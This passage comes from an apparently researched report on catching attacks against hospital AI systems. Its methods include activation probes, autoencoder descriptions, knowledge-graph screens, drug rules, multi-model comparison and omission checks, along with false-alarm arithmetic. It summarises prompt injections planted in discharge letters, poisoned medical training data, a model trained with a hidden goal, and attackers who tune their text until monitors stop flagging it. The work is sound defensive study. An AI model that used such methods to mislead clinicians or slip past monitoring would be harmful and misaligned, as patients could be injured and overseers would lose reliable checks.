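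An alarm can work even if some descriptions are false, as long as they change reliably under attack. With Gemma, the judge flagged only 2 of 100 clean letters. Accuracy matters more if staff use the descriptions to find out what the attacker wanted.

Another possibility is that the descriptions revealed the attacks mainly by repeating parts of the planted text, which still affected the activations while the model wrote its answer. In that case, a program that read the letter directly might do the same job with less computation. Both the style guide and the forged markers contained orders, which detectors such as PromptGuard 2 are best at detecting. Hauke and colleagues did not run PIShield or any other input detector on their cases, so their study doesn't show whether checking the internal state adds anything to a good scanner.

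### Models with nothing suspicious in the input

The internal state could be more useful when an attacker has tampered with the model itself, because the letter may contain nothing for a scanner to find. Hauke and colleagues tested only planted text. Outside medicine, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. AI agents investigating this model found the cause of its behaviour more often when they could read the autoencoder's descriptions. Some succeeded without access to the data that had produced the behaviour.

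The autoencoder also helped trace a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared, so the developers suspected mismatched training examples. They found some that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. Nobody had planted these examples, but an investigator could use strange descriptions to find poisoned data in the same way.

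Backdoors may be harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even if other methods can find it in the activations. Results also depend on the choice of layer. In the model with the hidden goal, an autoencoder for a later layer revealed individual habits but not their common cause.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters may not need a new autoencoder. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model.

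### Cost and access

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. The autoencoder requires far more. Hauke and colleagues' system has to process each case twice and then write a description for every token of the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a length of about 500 tokens per description, so a 200-token summary would require 100,000 tokens of description. That is about 12 times as many tokens as the check that compares judgements with findings uses for a whole record, though shorter descriptions would reduce the total.

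Describing only some of the tokens would save more compute but could miss the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens per response for signs that Claude recognised it was being tested. In one experiment they found fewer signs than Claude had openly written down, because the relevant passage was so short that the sample often missed it. A hospital might instead run a probe that needs little compute on every letter and use the autoencoder only when the probe raises an alarm, but the autoencoder would then not check any attacks that the probe missed.

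Training an autoencoder is also expensive. The final stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Anthropic has published trained autoencoders for Gemma and several other open models, so hospitals that run one of these models can skip the training.

A hospital that rents a closed model can't read its activations. Zou and colleagues suggest running the same letter through a small open model and applying the probe there. This can detect text planted in the letter, but it can't detect tampering with the rented model, because the probe doesn't read that model's internal state. The provider can monitor its own model, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes in many of its products.

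### Attackers who know about the monitor

An attacker who can run the same open model and the same probe can revise the planted text until the probe no longer flags it. Zou and colleagues simulated this with a program that had full access to both and searched for text that the probe would not flag but that would still produce the answer the attacker wanted. The probe missed at most 2% of the resulting attacks on each of four collections of ordinary language tasks. They suggest that evading the probe conflicts with controlling the model's answer, because text that makes the model follow an order also makes its activations more like those for an order.

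That is encouraging, but the program used only one search method and stopped after 100 rounds. Kale and Vishwanath cite other research in which attackers found inputs that made a model's activations look harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) cites a study in which researchers got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

Nobody has published such a test of the autoencoder on medical tasks. Hauke and colleagues call it the strongest test still to be done and suggest combining the autoencoder with a numerical probe to catch forged markers. An attacker might not need to search for long, since the monitor missed the drug recommendation with forged markers in 43 of 50 cases, even though the recommendation's designers had not tried to hide it from the monitor.

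## Can a manipulated answer be caught before anyone acts on it?

Software can still check for an attack after the model has written its answer and before a doctor or patient reads it. Like screening the input, this is possible even with a rented model.

### Comparing an answer with accepted medical knowledge

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, developed a much-cited check of this kind after poisoning their own models. They replaced parts of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with false medical articles and trained small language models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the models' medical text more harmful. For vaccines, this took 2,000 articles, and Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That probably means percentage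 points, because the researchers rated hundreds of passages by hand, too few to detect a relative increase of that size. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including medical exams. The exams may have been unlikely to reveal the damage, because models this small (1.3 or 4 billion parameters) probably do little better than guessing on licensing questions.

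Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models by prompting them to follow the best evidence, supplying research abstracts, or training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful text, though they might work better on models trained to follow instructions.

They therefore screened the output against a knowledge graph, a network of accepted relations between medical concepts, such as a drug and the diseases it may treat. Their graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, which a program had compiled from the research literature. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes the steps:

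1. GPT-4 extracts the medical statements from the text and rewrites each one as a concept, a relation and another concept.
2. A smaller model finds the closest entries in the graph by meaning, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks up the matched statement and flags it if the graph doesn't contain it.
4. If the original statement was negative, the program reverses the verdict. The graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for a stroke caused by bleeding, so the statement that aspirin does not treat such a stroke passes.

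The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The positive predictive value (P) follows from the F1 score and the sensitivity (S):

F1 = 2PS ÷ (P + S)

P = (F1 × S) ÷ (2S − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore false. That sounds tolerable, but most of the passages in the test were harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out the full result per 1,000 passages:

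| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful passages | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless passages | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The screen wrongly flagged 161 of 285 harmless passages, or 56%. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of 83%, almost as high as the screen's. In a hospital where nearly all answers are harmless, far more than one flag in five would be false.

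An incomplete graph makes this worse. Alber and colleagues also tried the screen with UMLS, a large medical vocabulary that contained only about 11% of the true relations. Sensitivity rose to 94.5%, but only because the screen flagged nearly everything, including, by the same calculation, about 92% of harmless passages. With an outdated graph, the screen would also flag correct advice about a new drug and could approve a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

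Poor extraction of the statements may cause many of the other false alarms. One version of the test, labelled "manual", presumably had people extract the statements, and its false-positive rate works out at about 22%. A model newer than GPT-4 might come closer to that rate. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the screen was developed, says it is easy to run on consumer hardware, but the tested version used GPT-4, which a hospital can't run on its own computers.

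Even a complete graph would miss advice that is generally accepted but wrong for the patient. For example, the screen would probably approve the nifedipine recommendations that Hauke and colleagues' attack produced. An attacker might also target the graph. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether malicious AI-written text could corrupt graphs built from medical literature, the kind Alber and colleagues used (*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*).

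### Rules about drugs and allergies

Prescribing software can apply fixed rules, such as warning against two drugs that are dangerous together. Such a rule would catch the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin that the poisoned GPT-4o recommended to most patients. Abtahi and colleagues suggest building these rules into clinical AI systems, so that a poisoned model's advice would break a rule that staff can inspect. The rules would still apply if a forged specialist opinion misled the model.

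A rule about allergies works only if the patient's allergies are in the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 565 consultation notes written by three commercial AI products. The largest group of confirmed failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. If such a note omits a penicillin allergy that is recorded nowhere else, the rule will not raise an alarm when a model later recommends penicillin.

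No published study appears to have measured how many attacks on clinical AI systems these rules would stop. They are likely to be most effective at catching forbidden drug combinations and impossible doses, and least effective when an attacker promotes one reasonable drug over another.

### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review answers that no written rule covers. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared such reviewers with clinicians on conversations about suicide risk. Of the 106 ratings in which clinicians agreed that the potential for harm was high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 82 (77.4%) and GPT-5.2 matched 90 (84.9%). Nobody had attacked the reviewers, so a hospital may see lower figures during an attack.

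A poisoned model can give a false answer with high confidence, so its confidence is a poor warning sign. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. On a general knowledge exam, this measure identified errors better than the first model's uncertainty did for 12 of 15 model pairs. It can't help when both models have learned the same falsehood.

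### Looking for disagreement among many models

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes giving the same case to many different models and showing the doctor all their diagnoses, including those that only a few models suggest. The demonstration used more than 30 models and 12 invented cases. Agreement ranged from 48% for a case of dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The purpose was to expose bias and uncertainty, and the demonstration included no attacks.

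In their later paper on data poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY to detect attacks. A hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden increase in disagreement about one group of patients. If one supplier's model disagrees with all the others, someone may have tampered with it. If the current models agree with each other but differ from their earlier versions, medical practice has probably changed.

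Abtahi and colleagues say that none of these arrangements has been validated. They leave open how many false alarms there would be and how much it would cost to run so many models. No one appears to have tested MEDLEY against attacks since.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary patient messages. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested AI tools on 2,000 messages from patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. A procedure that used disagreement to choose messages for clinicians to review caught 93.9% of the hazards, but it selected 878 of every 1,000 messages. Choosing that many at random would have caught about 88%, so disagreement was only slightly better than chance at identifying hazards.

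### Why models agree on the same mistake

Models often share errors even when nobody has attacked them. If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they do so much more often. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer also agreed more on errors, as did more accurate models, so a hospital that buys several of the best models may get opinions that are less independent than it expects.

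Asking one model the same question repeatedly is also unreliable. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small open model answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 licensing questions from MedQA, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then searched for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change.

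An attack can make agreement among models even stronger. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models from three suppliers the same retrieved documents for general knowledge questions. When the documents were poisoned, the models' agreement reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the attack succeeded in almost 99% of cases. A hospital that treated agreement as a sign of safety would have trusted nearly all of the manipulated answers.

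Models that read the same poisoned record all work from the same false evidence, as in the experiments where a planted note misled whole teams of agents. MEDLEY is therefore more likely to detect a poisoned model than a poisoned record. It might miss even a poisoned model if the false text came from public websites that several suppliers had used for training.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that giving models separate evidence makes them more independent of each other than choosing them from different suppliers does. A system could answer from each retrieved document separately and then compare the answers. For a discharge letter, one model might work from the letter and another from the pharmacy's own list of medicines.

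A small experiment supports this approach. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (2025), AI assistants colluded to mislead models acting as doctors on 50 medical questions. A reviewer model that relied on trusted guidelines gave the correct answer every time. However, the attacker had not altered those guidelines, so the result is little evidence of how the reviewer would perform if its sources were forged.

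### Finding what the answer leaves out

A summary that omits a blood thinner can consist entirely of true statements. Those statements will match the knowledge graph and break no drug rule, and several models may all correctly classify each one as accurate. The checker can find the omission only by comparing the summary with the record, which the judge in Hauke and colleagues' experiment could not do.

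Models are surprisingly bad at finding errors in clinical notes, even when they have the source. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs, the error was the removal of a fact that came up in the consultation. In the other 202, something was added or altered. They gave the notes and the consultation transcript to reviewer models, using eight different designs.

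The measure was how often the reviewer gave the flawed note a lower score than the intact one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several reviews did not make the reviewers usable.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no particular text to examine. Listing the facts in the transcript and then asking about each one separately worked best. In the discharge letter example, the program would first list the instruction to take a blood thinner for three months, then check whether the summary includes it.

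A program that checked each fact in a separate step caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. A single, longer request to a model caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both usually missed an omission when the note stated the same fact elsewhere. A summary could therefore mention a blood thinner in the account of the hospital stay, leave it out of the list of medicines to continue, and still pass.

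People may be better than models at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But those physicians were looking for errors, and a family doctor reading a summary to save time usually isn't.

A full record contains far more facts than any summary should include, so a checker also has to know which ones matter. MED-OMIT, an earlier method, estimates a fact's importance by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learn it from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use:

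1. A language model compares old hospital notes with the clinician's summary of the same stay and marks which sentences the summary reflects.
2. A smaller model learns from these examples to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences that it ranks highest.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of them, and the program reports those that are missing.

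The researchers used 5,000 hospital stays for training and testing. Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 omissions (56.4%) clinically meaningful, and both considered 71 (28.4%) meaningful. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the counts were 83 and 17. Checking a summary with OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

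Nobody measured how many important omissions the program missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. A separate test suggests that it missed some, since the 100 highest-ranked sentences contained only about 52% of those that the clinicians' summaries reflected. The program never checks lower-ranked sentences, although they are probably less important on average.

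Omissions are also common without an attacker. In the review, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. Lin and colleagues cite another evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. An alarm about a missing fact can protect the patient, but it is therefore weak evidence of tampering. A hospital would learn more by logging the alarms and looking for a pattern, such as the same drug disappearing from many summaries.

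Neither Lin and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker. An attacker could plant text in a letter to mislead the checking model as well as the summariser, or add a false statement that a specialist had stopped the blood thinner. Listing the facts might still help in the second case, because the original prescription would remain in the letter and the checker could report that the summary had left it out.

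When a patient asks a chatbot a general question, there may be no record to check the answer against. The answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that some answers to questions about respiratory conditions gave relevant information but omitted an essential warning sign. To catch such omissions, a checker would need a list of the warnings each kind of answer must contain, and someone would have to write the list and keep it up to date.

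For a few high-risk drugs, hospitals could use a simpler check that needs no language model. A program could search the summary for the name of each such drug on the pharmacy's discharge list. If one was missing, such as a blood thinner, the program would hold the summary until someone had looked at it. Planted instructions could not make this program ignore the drug, but it would miss the omission if the attacker had also deleted the drug from the pharmacy's list.

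## How many false alarms would a detector raise in daily use?

All the checks described so far will sometimes flag a clean letter, and someone then has to deal with the alarm. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how often attacks occur as well as on how good the detector is. If a is the share of inputs that contain an attack, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then real alarms make up a × s of all inputs and false alarms (1 − a) × f:

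positive predictive value = (a × s) ÷ (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

PIShield, the probe that Zou and colleagues tested on general text, had a sensitivity of 98.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If it did equally well on 10,000 hospital letters, the results would be:

| Letters with an attack | Real alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 at most | 50 | 1.9% |
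| 10 | 10 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 67% |

When attacks are rare, higher sensitivity would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. Catching every attack would raise that share in the top row only from 1.93% to 1.96%. At a rate of one attack in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same effect for a detector with an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary test data. Its positive predictive value fell from 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 was.

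A detector can still be worth having if only 2% of its alarms are real attacks. A hospital that handles 200 letters a day would take 50 days to process 10,000, so it would get about one false alarm a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to check (an invented figure), staff would spend about eight hours on checks for every attack they found. That could be a good use of their time if the attack would have removed a blood thinner from many summaries.

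The workload also depends on what counts as one input. Some detectors read a long text in pieces and flag the whole text if any piece looks suspicious. If each piece has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, a clean text of N pieces sets off an alarm with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per piece of text has a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a 2,000-word document read in 402 pieces. By the same formula, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per letter gives about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm for a patient whose record contains 20 letters.

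In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the total is somewhat lower than it would be if they were independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led the work on DataSentinel) tested detectors on the data that software tools return to AI agents. One detector, PIGuard, wrongly flagged 29.5% of clean outputs and would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks. Tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, so independent errors would have interrupted about 71%. A hospital should therefore ask whether a supplier's false-positive rate is per piece, per document or per patient.

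### How little a small clean sample proves

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in 50 clean cases. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of that result is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which is 2.5% when f is 7.1%. The 95% confidence interval for f therefore runs from 0% to 7.1%. At the upper end, a hospital with 200 letters a day would get about 14 false alarms a day.

Published tests are often small, which leaves the true false-alarm rate uncertain. Hauke and colleagues' monitor flagged one of 50 clean letters in the summary task, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 10.5%. *PVDetector* (2026), which describes a detector for narrow-purpose AI agents, used 100 harmless queries to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms at or below 1%. Even one false alarm in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate above 5%.

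To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,700 clean cases with no false alarms, or about 5,600 with one. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would almost always fail the 3,700-case test, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would pass it about 69% of the time.

Hospitals have plenty of clean letters. At 200 a day, a hospital could run the detector on 3,700 in less than three weeks, recording its alarms without acting on them. An occasional real attack among the letters would barely change the estimated false alarm rate. But the letters should come from many clinics and authors, because testing thousands of letters written from one template comes close to repeating a single test.

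### What happens to alarms on a ward

There seem to be no published figures on how hospital staff respond to alarms about attacks on AI. The closest evidence comes from prescribing software. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions. Estimates of how many alerts clinicians were wrong to override ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

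Doctors may have good reasons to override a warning, so a high override rate doesn't prove that irrelevant alarms have caused alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital could do this for attack alarms by occasionally inserting tampered letters about fictitious patients and counting how many of the resulting alarms staff investigate.

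There is some evidence that clinicians become less vigilant when they receive more alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the true ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and did not follow them over time, so it can't show that the alerts were the cause.

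Doctors also review alerts quickly. The median was seven seconds in *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, though that was based on only 26 alerts. Seven seconds may be enough to reconsider a familiar drug, but not to search a long record for a planted sentence. Doctors can check a drug warning against what they know about the patient, but a warning that a letter may contain a prompt injection gives them little to check. A hospital would probably do better to mark the suspicious passage and send the alarm to a small team that includes a pharmacist and a security specialist.

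### Block, hold, log or withdraw

| Response | Cost of a wrong alarm | Benefit if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | A few minutes of staff time | Helps later patients, but not this one |
| Hold the output for review | Delay until someone answers | Protects this patient if the reviewer recognises the attack |
| Block the output | The doctor has to work without it | Protects this patient |
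| Withdraw the model | Every patient's doctor has to work without it | Also stops attacks that the detector misses |

Responding to alarms is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents when an alarm is real, multiplied by the positive predictive value, exceeds the harm it causes when an alarm is false, multiplied by the share of alarms that are false. With one attack in 10,000 letters, there are about 51 false alarms for every real one, so responding to a real alarm must prevent at least 51 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. Some detected attacks would have failed anyway, so stopping one that would have succeeded must prevent even more harm.

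Stronger responses change what doctors do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. Simple reminders stopped 0.99% of them. Warnings that required the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason stopped 54.2%, and mandatory blocks stopped 96.9%. The software applied the three levels to different kinds of problem, so some of the difference may reflect how serious the problems were.

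For some warnings, the software sent the doctor's reasons to a pharmacist for review. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the software released the prescription. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews (21%). A hospital that holds AI outputs for review also has to decide what happens when nobody answers, because releasing an output automatically would let an attack through and holding it indefinitely would in effect block it.

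Blocking can delay care even when the alarm is correct. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a warning that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. Doctors did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But an ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received one of the drugs late, though none was harmed. The warning had fired 194 times, so about one alert in 50 led to a delay.

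The right response therefore depends on what the AI system does. Blocking a summary does little harm if the family doctor can read the original letter, but blocking an urgent sepsis warning could lead to a patient's death. A hospital could block suspicious summaries immediately and show suspicious sepsis warnings with a note that someone is checking them.

If one letter in 10,000 is an attack, withdrawing the model after a single alarm would be a mistake about 98% of the time. Several alarms close together are stronger evidence of an attack. If false alarms occurred independently at an average of one a day, five or more on the same day would happen by chance only about once in nine months. But a new letter template could also set off many alarms at once, so staff should check what the flagged letters have in common before switching the system off. Waiting for more alarms makes the decision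 more certain but slower, as does raising the threshold of a CUSUM chart.

### Combining two detectors

A hospital could act only when two detectors agree. Suppose that each has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and that 100 of a million letters contain an attack. If their errors are independent, both detectors flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks and 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of clean letters:

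| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Either detector, independent errors | 99 | 9,974 | 1.0% |
| Both detectors, independent errors | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| Both detectors, half of false alarms shared | 81 | 2,500 | 3.1% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a letter misses nine more attacks but removes nearly all of the false alarms, provided their errors are independent. If half of the clean letters that set off one detector also set off the other, most of the benefit disappears. That could easily happen with discharge letters, because two detectors that look for instructions may both flag the same unusual instruction to a patient. A hospital can measure the overlap during a silent trial by counting the clean letters that both detectors flag.

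Detectors can also miss the same attacks. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean texts, then tested it on BIPIA, a collection of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers about code. Some of these attacks tell the model to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA examples, caught 93% of these unrelated-task attacks, but none of the other methods Liu tested on them caught more than 39%.

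In other cases, detectors miss different attacks, so requiring them to agree would miss attacks that one of them catches. BIPIA includes attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, which are the closest to a planted omission in a summary. A small detector called Sheltron caught 87% of these, while a general-purpose language model that Liu had asked to look for unrequested actions caught 1%. Requiring both to agree would catch at most 1%. Accepting an alarm from either would catch at least 87% and raise false alarms on no more than 2% of clean texts.

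Hauke and colleagues' results support this. A detector that required the internal state and the answer to agree would have missed 48 of the 50 letters in which a planted style guide contained instructions to leave out diagnoses.

An attacker has to evade only one detector if the hospital requires both to flag an output before raising an alarm, but must evade both if either can raise it alone. As a compromise, the hospital could hold an output when both detectors flag it and log it when only one does.

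### What a convincing test needs

A detector should be tested on attacks that its developers did not use, placed in documents that are also unfamiliar. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, the collection of attacks on AI agents. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks missing from the training data, but these appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables as the training examples.

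Training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it in a new setting. When Liu planted attacks in simulated shop records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Tests on existing attacks overstate how well a detector will protect against attackers who know how it works, even if the attacks and documents are new to the detector.

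The clean examples should be real clinical text in the format that the detector will receive. PIGuard wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean texts in Zou and colleagues' tests but 29.5% of tool outputs in Liu's test, including one that just confirmed a password change. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 66.9% of simulated customer service records. Hospital records also mix prose with field names, codes and tables, so a low false alarm rate on ordinary prose is weak evidence of a low rate on hospital records.

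Testing a detector on invented harmless examples can make its false alarm rate look too low. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples, written to resemble attacks, to a detector's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on new examples of the same kind, but hardly changed on harmless prompts from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Two other detectors raised almost no false alarms on medical text, but the test used only 250 examples from a collection of medical questions and answers.

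The test should use current models. Liu's general-purpose judges and the model that PIShield reads all date from 2024, and newer models might recognise attacks better. Some attacks might also fail to change a newer model's output, so the test should report sensitivity separately for attacks that do change it. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

Developers should choose and state the alarm threshold before the test, then leave it unchanged. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for judging detectors at thresholds that keep false alarms low, because a detector with good overall scores may still block too many legitimate requests. The best threshold can also vary between training runs. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting values, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

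Liu chose each threshold on the same clean texts used for the test, which Liu acknowledges favours the detectors. A hospital should set the threshold on one collection of clean letters and measure false alarms on another. It would also need about 400 letters containing attacks to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within 3 percentage points.

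## What do hospitals, suppliers and regulators watch for today?

Most American hospitals that use AI check at least some of it, but the checks they report concern accuracy and bias, not attacks. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. About half of the country's non-federal acute care hospitals replied, and 71% of those used predictive AI within their record system. This figure covers models that calculate a score, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, but not language models that write summaries.

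The hospitals that used predictive AI reported these checks (the last column is what remains after the other answers):

| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | No models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% | 3% |

Few hospitals reported no checks, but a sizeable minority didn't know. The chief information officer usually answers the survey, and if that person doesn't know, an investigator might have trouble finding earlier results to compare with. The figures also don't show how often hospitals repeat a check. A hospital that looks at its results once a year could give the same answer as one that updates a CUSUM chart after every patient.

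Healthcare Dive reports lower figures from an earlier study in *Health Affairs*, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Chang and colleagues report similar shares for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023 (63% for accuracy and 44% for bias). The two reports may therefore differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that checked only a few of their models.

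At 74% of hospitals, several groups share responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. The most common is a special committee or task force (66%), followed by department heads (60%), and the least common is IT staff (41%). A clinical committee may be good at recognising strange advice, but IT staff are more likely to notice that someone has replaced a model file or rewritten a system prompt. If the two groups don't talk, an attack that leaves both kinds of trace could go unrecognised.

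The American Hospital Association (2026) has since widened its questionnaire and now asks separately about language models and AI agents, and about whether hospitals use AI to write discharge summaries or summarise a patient's chart. It also asks hospitals to report the share of their AI tools for which they have information about training data and test results. The answers should show how many hospitals could start to check where a model came from.

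Money is probably one reason hospitals don't do more. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book, the median hospital allotted 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Four in five leaders said it was hard to verify suppliers' claims about AI without formal governance.

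Outside advice to hospitals also concentrates on ordinary faults. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, safety monitoring, and transparency and training. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) says ECRI was concerned about false, misleading or biased answers from tools that nobody has validated for health care. An attacker could make a reliable tool give such answers too, but a hospital that followed the warning would look for unreliable tools, not for tampering.

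Parkview, an American health system, has a steering committee that reviews its live AI tools for bias and drift, according to *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. The committee might notice an attack that made a model less accurate, but it could mistake the attack for bias or drift.

The US military has asked clinicians to look for weaknesses in clinical AI. In *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the journalist Fox describes an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health care analysts compared three language models on summarising notes and giving medical advice. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. That total counts both together, so it doesn't show how many would have been useful to an attacker. The exercise shows that clinical staff can take part in such a test in large numbers.

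### What one supplier promises to log

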